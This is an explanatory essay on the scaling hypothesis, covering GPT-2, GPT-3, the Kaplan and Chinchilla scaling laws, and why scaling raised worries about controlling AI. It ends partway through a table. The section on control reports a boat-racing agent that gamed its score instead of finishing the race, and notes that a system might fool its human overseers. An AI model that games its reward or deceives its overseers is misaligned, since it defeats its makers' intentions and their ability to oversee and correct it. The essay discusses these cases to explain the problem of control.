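# The scaling hypothesis from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and why it raised the problem of control

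## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks, given enough scale, will develop general intelligence without fundamentally new methods. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The hypothesis is old, but few researchers held it until 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI announced the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published measurements of how such models improve as they grow. Some of the people who did this work came to believe that very capable systems would arrive before anyone knew how to control them.

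That belief rests on a chain of reasoning that starts from something engineers can measure precisely: how badly a model predicts text.

### Tokens, parameters, data and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that made the study of scale quantitative, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In its collection of web pages, a word averaged 1.4 tokens and a token averaged 4.3 characters. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to all 50,257 tokens, and nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer passage.

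The adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters, and their count is the model's size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. (Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that only encode tokens and their positions, because the trends came out cleaner without them, so counts can differ a little between papers.)

The training data is a large amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had 20.3 million documents, about 23 billion tokens, and held back 660 million tokens for testing. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the procedure runs the model over one passage after another, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody labels the text or marks which parts of it matter. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2,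 described the whole objective as predicting the next word, given all the previous ones.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A model of this kind needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

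C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The totals are so large that researchers count them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations; OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen put the training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 300 billion tokens. "Scale" means model size, data and compute together.

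### Loss

The measure of how well a model predicts is its loss. For a single token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log p.

Suppose the text continues with "Paris" and the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The penalty is 2.30 nats with the natural logarithm, or 3.32 bits with the logarithm to base 2. These are the same quantity in different units, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity expresses this quantity by undoing the logarithm, so it is the same in either unit: e^2.30 and 2^3.32 are both about 10. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction was as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens.

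The loss would have been only 0.69 nats if the model had given the right token a probability of 0.5, and zero if it had been certain of that token. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.61 nats, so a model that nearly rules out the token that comes next has a high loss. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

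A model's loss is the average of these penalties over a large body of text, usually text it did not see in training. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because human writing is not fully predictable. Published losses use different units, with some in nats and others in bits, and some per character instead of per token. At 4.3 characters per token, a loss of 3.32 bits per token equals 0.77 bits per character.

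### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that a model with low loss is intelligent. Branwen's essay, written in response to GPT-3, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis.

The strong version requires an architecture, the fixed plan by which a network's calculations connect, that is general and keeps working as it grows. Once researchers have one, Branwen wrote, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will follow. This is because, if the training data is varied and difficult enough, tricks that cover only part of it stop helping, and the easiest remaining way to do well on all of it is to acquire general skills. Researchers don't have to design reasoning or planning as a component. Branwen compared this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

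Under the strong version, text prediction alone may not be enough, but the missing pieces are not deep inventions. Branwen called GPT-3 a big part of the picture but not all of it, and described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning (training by reward) on top of large, simple networks.

Branwen attributed the weak version to DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owned. On this view, building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) requires researchers to "find the right algorithms", more or less by reproducing the mammalian brain one module at a time. They must invent and tune separate modules for memory, exploration, planning and other abilities. Computing power also matters a great deal, because it helps researchers search for the modules and lets them scale up each one they find. On this view, no special ingredient separates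 people from rodents, so a laboratory that had built the equivalent of a rat would be most of the way to building the equivalent of a human.

Branwen was interpreting DeepMind from outside. Branwen attributed the view mainly to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, and was unsure whether Shane Legg, another founder, shared it.

Both versions predict that large networks will produce general intelligence, but they differ on the main obstacle. If the weak version is right, progress depends on a series of discoveries, and Branwen guessed that DeepMind's route would take another decade or two. Because the builders would design each module for a purpose, they would also meet few surprises until they put the modules together. If the strong version is right, the main obstacle is unwillingness to pay for larger training runs, and abilities that nobody planned can appear.

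### From scale to the problem of control

The case for worry combines the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, or something close to it, with claims about money, time and the state of safety research. It has five steps.

1. Loss falls predictably as scale increases.
2. Lower loss brings general ability, including abilities that nobody trained for specifically.
3. Companies or governments can afford much more scale, and they will buy it.
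4. Very capable systems will therefore come soon, within years or a few decades.
5. Nobody knows how to control such systems.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a critic of the idea described the enthusiasts' route from GPT to AGI in a similar way. The argument starts from the premise that loss will keep improving, and the critic noted that Branwen and others had argued roughly the same thing.

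A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Loss might keep falling without the important abilities appearing, or the abilities might be achievable but too expensive for anyone to pursue. The forecast in step 4 depends on all three claims before it. The claim about control does not depend on the forecast, since a method can be missing whether or not anyone needs it yet. The two together make the problem urgent, because if capable systems were a century away, researchers would have plenty of time to learn how to control them.

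"Control" here covers three different tasks, which I will call foresight, direction and oversight.

Foresight means knowing what a system will be able to do before people build or release it. Branwen could not tell what a successor to GPT-3 with up to a thousand times the compute would learn, and knew of no one who could.

Direction means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) gives an example from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, with the score as its reward. The boat never finished the race because it kept circling in the middle of the course to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire on each lap. The program was good at getting points, but the score was a poor measure of what its makers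 wanted.

Oversight means noticing when a system departs from its makers' intentions, and being able to stop it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrated the difficulty of oversight with chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, although the reverse is easy. Anthropic, which Amodei, Clark and other former OpenAI staff founded, worried that human judges might know too little to give accurate feedback, that a system might fool them, or that they might judge well but not often enough.

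Misuse is a separate problem from control. It is harm by people who use a system as they wish, and a perfectly obedient system does nothing to prevent it. The boat, by contrast, went wrong without anyone meaning harm. Anthropic's scenarios also treat the two problems separately. Even in the optimistic case, where existing techniques are enough to make AI systems behave as intended, deliberate misuse remains a main risk.

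### What was in print, and when

By the end of 2020 most of the argument was public, but its parts had appeared separately, and some were stated more firmly than others.

The claim about loss was the firmest. OpenAI had written in 2018 that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many domains, and in January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published fitted formulas for the loss of language models. The OpenAI researchers were more careful about general ability. In the GPT-2 announcement, they hypothesized that tasks such as translation and summarization are part of language modelling, so more compute and data should improve performance on them too. Kaplan and colleagues still listed the link between loss and useful tasks as something to investigate. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that loss correlates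 well with performance on many tasks, but they expected pure prediction to run into limits at some point. Branwen went further and argued outright that ideal prediction of text would require true understanding.

In 2020, it was easy to show that much larger runs were affordable, but less clear that anyone would pay for them. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, compared with a world hardware budget of a trillion dollars a year. OpenAI pointed to economic incentives for paying for larger runs, but Branwen, who wanted people to take scaling seriously, thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3.

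In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel noted that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the growth in training compute to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Garfinkel thought the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

The claim about control barely appears in the papers and announcements of those years. In 2018 OpenAI called for work on "both safety and malicious use" without saying what the safety problem was. The GPT-2 announcement said OpenAI was withholding the full model because it could be misused for misleading news, impersonation, abusive content, spam and phishing. Brown and colleagues also discussed misuse, along with bias and energy use, when they considered GPT-3's wider effects. Two remarks in the technical papers do bear on control. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement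 in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, which would make those changes harder to foresee. Brown and colleagues conceded that GPT-3's decisions were not easily interpretable, which makes oversight harder.

In March 2023, Anthropic published a statement that set out nearly the whole argument. Citing scaling laws and the low cost of training compared with big scientific projects, Anthropic argued that AI systems might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It also admitted that "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic considered this picture more likely right than wrong, but wrote that the systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern.

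In a speech in October 2025, Clark remembered walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the period of GPT-1 and GPT-2, feeling that they could see where the technology was heading when others could not, and being "a little frightened". This recollection, some six years later, is weaker evidence of what they thought in 2019 than a document from the time would be. Clark said that people are "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", but did not predict disaster. The speech expressed optimism, though not certainty, that people could learn to make such systems work for them.

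## From early bets on computing power to GPT-2

The idea that progress in AI follows computing power is older than language models. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called it an old belief of a few pioneers and pointed to the forecasts of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. To estimate the computing speed needed for human-level performance, Moravec started with the retina, nerve tissue whose work robot vision programs could partly reproduce. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each comparable detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS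 (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Given how fast the price of computing was falling, Moravec expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s.

The estimate depends on a single conversion from nerve tissue to computer instructions, and it covers only the hardware. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", but a fast computer still needs a program. He noticed that programs relied more on learning as computers got faster. Early software for reading printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and later software learned typefaces from examples. Even so, in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, well after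 the hardware became cheap.

### Error curves and the growth of compute

Moravec had no measured relation between the resources that go into a learning system and how well it performs. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, produced one in 2017. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they cut the training data into slices, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model for every slice. In all four fields, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

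error ≈ α × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number. Every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^β. For language models that predicted whole words, β was −0.0656. Doubling the data therefore cut the loss by only about 4.4%, and at that rate it would take some 39,000 times as much data to halve it. Image classifiers improved much faster. With β at −0.309, each doubling removed about 19% of their errors.

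Hestness and colleagues at Baidu also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different designs for word prediction had almost the same exponent. They concluded that new architectures depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can plan to collect more data and buy more computers.

The result had limits. The curves had to flatten eventually because some error is irreducible, though none of the real applications had reached that point. The largest runs tended to have more error than the curve predicted until the researchers retuned the training settings. Each curve described one task that the network had trained for, so it gave no reason to expect ability at other tasks. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) listed several earlier reports of power laws, but called the Baidu pattern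 "strikingly consistent" across a large set of experiments.

In May 2018, OpenAI published an analysis of the growth in training compute. Since 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. Most of the growth came from researchers using more chips in parallel and paying for them. Moravec had assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, but by 2018 the leading laboratories were no longer waiting for prices to fall.

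The analysis could not show that compute caused the progress, because OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. The analysis also listed important results from small runs. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture of all the GPT models, which lets a network use any earlier token in a passage to predict the next one. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, while the largest runs used more than a thousand.

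### The Big Blob of Compute and the Bitter Lesson

Amodei, who worked on that analysis and on GPT-2, had by then written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Outsiders know it only through Amodei's later accounts. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei described forming the view gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting at Baidu. Amodei's first job in AI was to build the best possible speech recognition system there, and more layers, longer training and more data all helped in very consistent ways. Amodei first took this for a peculiarity of speech recognition, then saw the same pattern in robotics and in programs that played the video game Dota.

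Amodei gave the contents of the memo in 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques matter little, according to the memo, and only about seven things matter much:

1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and its breadth;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that remains useful at any scale, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal for a reward;
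6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network stable during training.

The memo was not specifically about language models. Its date is uncertain because Amodei placed it in 2017 but also remembered that GPT-1, which OpenAI published in 2018, had just come out. He was also recalling the list from memory ("I think I listed seven of them").

The list omits architecture, but Amodei probably did not think it irrelevant. In the 2023 interview, he said that older networks without the Transformer's ability to look far back in a text would improve along a different slope. This is somewhat at odds with the Baidu finding that architecture does not change the slope, although Hestness and colleagues did not test Transformers. His remark is broadly consistent with the strong scaling hypothesis, which also requires a suitable architecture.

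In the best-known essay on the general idea, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge the obvious way to improve a program. This helps for a while, but then computers get much faster, and a simpler method that can use the extra speed overtakes the program. Sutton's examples were chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, then Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the methods that seemed to scale without limit.

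Amodei regards Sutton's "bitter lesson" as basically the same hypothesis as the Big Blob, but Sutton claimed less. His essay is about which kinds of method last. He did not say that any existing method was sufficient for general intelligence or mention GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier. He later turned out to be sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, the objection is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built training exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. A person can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still think the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing.

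### How OpenAI built GPT-2

GPT-1 had learned to predict text and then needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on labelled examples, for each task. Amodei remembered GPT-1 as the result that settled the matter, because a language model turned out to be "sort of halfway to everywhere". GPT-2 was a deliberate enlargement of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The other changes, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), were small. The researchers moved some normalization steps, adjusted the starting values of the parameters and doubled the length of text the model could take in, to 1,024 tokens.

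OpenAI trained four models to predict the next token, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the paper used the name GPT-2 only for the largest.

The training data departed further from earlier work. Earlier language models had mostly trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. Radford and colleagues wanted as much variety as possible, but found that indiscriminate collections of web pages contained a lot of gibberish. So they collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had at least three points from other users. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, slightly over 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it.

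Amodei later gave this breadth much of the credit. GPT-1 had trained mainly on fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not help much elsewhere. Amodei told Patel that the models started to generalize only when they were trained on a broad sample of the internet.

### How a prompt selects a task

A program that predicts text has no setting for translation. Radford and colleagues described an ordinary single-task system as one that estimates

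p(output | input),

the probability of each possible output for a given input. A general system must also take account of what it is supposed to do with the input, so it has to estimate

p(output | input, task).

For a language model, the task, the input and the output can all be text, and many passages on the web contain all three. On one page in the training data, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says it sounds better in French, as "parfum". To predict that last word, a model has to translate "perfume" into French.

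A perfect predictor of text that includes translations would also be a perfect translator, since it would have to predict the translations too. Real training never produces a perfect predictor, but Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn tasks this way, and they set out to test the idea.

To use GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers wrote the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the answer. For translation, the prompt held several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. It stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a summary. For factual questions, the prompt began with sample questions and their answers.

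The model's parameters stay the same, and only the prompt changes. Doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt is now called in-context learning. OpenAI described all these results as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the specific task, although the prompts for translation and factual questions included examples.

Removing the prompt "TL;DR:" lowered the average score for summaries from 21.4 to 15.0 on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

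### Strong and weak results

GPT-2 did best on tests close to its training objective. On LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. On the Children's Book Test, the model must pick which of ten words was removed from a story. WikiText-103 measures perplexity on encyclopedia articles and One Billion Word measures it on shuffled sentences, with lower scores being better.

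| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's Book Test, names | WikiText-103 perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | 87.65% | 83.4% | 37.50 | 75.20 |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 92.35% | 87.1% | 26.37 | 55.72 |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 93.45% | 88.0% | 22.05 | 44.58 |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 93.30% | 89.05% | 17.48 | 42.16 |
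| Previous record | 59.23% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 18.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was One Billion Word, where its perplexity was nearly twice the record. Radford and colleagues blamed the shuffling of the dataset's sentences, which destroys all context longer than a sentence.

GPT-2's accuracy on LAMBADA was at first 52.66%, because it often chose a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. The researchers raised this to a record 63.24% by adding a filter that ruled out very common words. The previous record-holder had a different restriction and could choose only words already in the passage. People score above 95% on the test.

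GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. The test has only 273 questions, so GPT-2 beat the record by about 19 questions.

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's reading comprehension on CoQA, a set of conversations about documents. GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some of this performance came from shallow tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.

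Other results were poor. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in a set called Natural Questions, while systems that could look things up answered 30% to 50%. Its summaries scored 21.4, barely better than three random sentences from the article, which scored 21.0. Copying the first three sentences scored 31.6. Translating into French, GPT-2 scored 5 points on the standard BLEU scale, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. Translating from French, it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. But the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all.

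Memorized test questions explain little of GPT-2's performance. When Radford and colleagues excluded every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with the training data, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The text GPT-2 generated made a stronger impression than its benchmark scores. According to OpenAI, the model could stay coherent for a page or more, and about half of its samples on familiar topics were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

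### Four points on a curve

The differences between the four models mattered more for the scaling hypothesis than any single score. Radford and colleagues wrote that increasing a model's capacity improves performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". If that is right, each doubling in size adds about the same number of points to a model's score.

The published scores fit this only loosely. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose by about 6.1 points per doubling between the two smallest models, then by 4.1 and 3.1. Performance on common nouns fell slightly at the last step. Perplexity on One Billion Word improved steadily and then almost stopped improving, but on WikiText-103 the last step was as good as the first. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that their results were "much noisier across tasks" than the Baidu curves, but suggested that similar trends held and continued beyond a billion parameters.

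A forecast from these results depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. If accuracy on LAMBADA kept rising by 6.1 points with each doubling in model size, a model would need about 58 billion parameters to match people, at 95%. At 3.1 points per doubling, it would need about 2 trillion. If the gains kept shrinking as they had so far, no size might be enough. In 2019 there was little basis for choosing between these forecasts, because the largest model was only 13 times the size of the smallest and all four shared one architecture and one dataset.

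The comparison's one real strength was that all four models trained on the same text, so differences in data couldn't explain why the larger ones were nearly always better. GPT-2's superiority to GPT-1 could have come from either size or data, since it differed from GPT-1 in both. On Natural Questions, the smallest of the four did no better than the 1% scored by a trivial program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2 scored 4.1%, with 5.3 times as many correct answers as the smallest model. That was still a very bad score, but the ability had hardly existed at a thirteenth of the size.

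There was also good evidence that the models had not reached their limit. Even the largest model underfitted its training text, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from it. It did about as well on text the researchers had held back, a sign that it had not overfitted by learning the peculiarities of the training text, and its predictions were still improving when training stopped. More training or a larger model would probably reduce the loss further. This was a good reason to try a larger model, but it did not show how far the improvement would go or which abilities would come with it. Radford and colleagues thought that GPT-2 was probably no better than chance at many practical tasks, and that without fine-tuning it was "far from use-able".

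Amodei was impressed by small signs of generality. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though not very well. But in 2026, after the bet had succeeded, Amodei recalled to Patel that in 2019 "this was a 50/50 thing", and added that anyone else would have given much lower odds. Branwen was also unsure. After GPT-2, the results of several larger models from other laboratories made Branwen think that the curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters.

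## How scaling laws measure and predict loss

OpenAI's four GPT-2 models showed a rough trend across many tests. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a much cleaner one by focusing on loss and training models over a far wider range of sizes. They summarized the results in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

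### Varying one factor at a time

The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using about half a million tokens for each update, or 131 billion in total. The larger runs therefore went through the same text several times.

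A model can predict badly because it is too small, because it had too little text to learn from, or because training stopped too early. Kaplan and colleagues separated these causes by arranging their experiments so that only one factor held the model back:

- To measure the effect of size, they trained models of many sizes on all the text until the loss had almost stopped falling.
- To measure the effect of data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer improved.
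- To measure the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes that had used the same amount of compute, and kept the best one.

They also changed the shape of the network while keeping the number of parameters the same, which made little difference to the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. A formula for the loss could therefore use the number of parameters and ignore most other details of the design.

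### The three power laws

With the loss L in nats per token, the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the compute C in petaflop/s-days, the fitted laws were:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Each law holds only when nothing else limits the model. The law for size requires plenty of text and long training, and the law for compute requires the best model size for the available compute.

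The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a cut of about 5%. Doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%. Ten times as much compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The large constants in the formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

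For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio in the first law is about 58,700, so the predicted loss is 58,700^0.076, or 2.30 nats. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the ratio is about 503 and the predicted loss is 1.60 nats.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. The lines held as compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million, model size by about a million, and data by a little over a hundred. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of any of the lines. Other curves they tried, such as a logarithm, fitted the results for model size visibly worse. Two runs that differed only in their random starting values typically ended with losses about 0.02 nats apart, while doubling the size of a billion-parameter model lowered the loss by more than 0.1 nats, so the trend was easy to tell from chance.

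Kaplan and colleagues also tested how general the laws were. Their models had trained only on web pages, but on books and Wikipedia the loss fell in parallel with the loss on web text, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. Architecture mattered more than the shape of the network. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did. They did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction depends on more of the preceding text.

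### GPT-3's loss and an error about units

GPT-3 tested the laws on much larger models. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Their loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the curve fitted to these runs:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048.

At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives 1.73 nats. The earlier law for compute gives almost the same value, 1.76.

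The law for size gave only 1.60, but it assumes unlimited text. Kaplan and colleagues had a combined formula for models that are short of both parameters and text:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103.

For GPT-3, the term for size is about 79 and the term for data is 60. Their sum, raised to the power 0.103, gives a loss of 1.66 nats. So even by OpenAI's own formula, limited data accounted for a good part of GPT-3's remaining loss.

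In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. This is a mistake because the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10 on web text like its training data, which is a loss of 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. Measured in nats, the loss therefore fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or about 25%. Perplexity came closer to halving, falling from about 10 to about 5.6. Both comparisons are rough because the models were tested on different text.

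The error affects Branwen's forecast. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the curve gives a loss of 1.24 nats. Branwen asked what "another ~30% improvement" might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a 50% drop. The drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was actually about 25%, so the next step would be slightly larger than the last one, not much smaller. GPT-3's new abilities also came with a smaller fall in loss than Branwen thought.

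### How to spend a compute budget

Since training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In their experiments, the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

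Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer updates. Training a very large model and stopping early therefore uses less compute. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach, whereas researchers usually trained to within about 2%. Stopping early would require 2.7 times as many parameters to reach the same loss, but 65% less compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

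Their paper also pointed out that this advice could not hold indefinitely. If model size N grows as C^0.73, the amount of text grows only as C^0.27. But to avoid overfitting, the text has to grow as N^0.74, or about C^0.54, so it falls further behind what the model needs as the budget grows. The law for data limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text, and under this advice that limit falls only as about C^−0.03. The law for compute has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05, so it eventually predicts a loss lower than the available text allows. At least one of the laws must therefore fail.

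Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two lines cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion-parameter model, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and the rounded values in their paper put the crossing nearer 10^5. They called the crossing "still many orders of magnitude away", which was true of the models they had trained. A few months later, training GPT-3 took more than a third of the estimated 10^4 petaflop/s-days.

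They tentatively suggested that a model that reached the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is. If so, progress from scaling up text prediction would stop soon after GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla correction

The advice to favour size turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes three ways they estimated how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. First, they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets and looked for the best model size within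 each, and every graph of loss against size had a clear lowest point. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer. The best model size grows as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, compared with C^0.73 in the 2020 estimate. Each time a laboratory doubles the number of parameters, it should therefore also roughly double the number of tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the last, smallest updates bring much of the improvement. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there, so the experiments underestimated how well short runs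 could do. This bias was greatest at small compute budgets, where the best runs are short, and it shrank as budgets grew. That made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

Model size also contributed to the difference in results. Many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the DeepMind models had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and the best model size is slightly curved, so extrapolating from very small models gives a different answer than extrapolating from larger ones.

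Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations by training a model for each on a budget of 10^21 operations. The older recommendation was a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs was one of about 2.8 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

The fitted formula splits the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first part, 1.69 nats, is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents can't be compared directly with the much smaller ones from 2020, because they describe only the part of the loss that scale can remove, while the 2020 laws had no constant term and their exponents describe the whole loss.

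The table applies the formula to GPT-3, Gopher (DeepMind's largest language model at the time), and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusion.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
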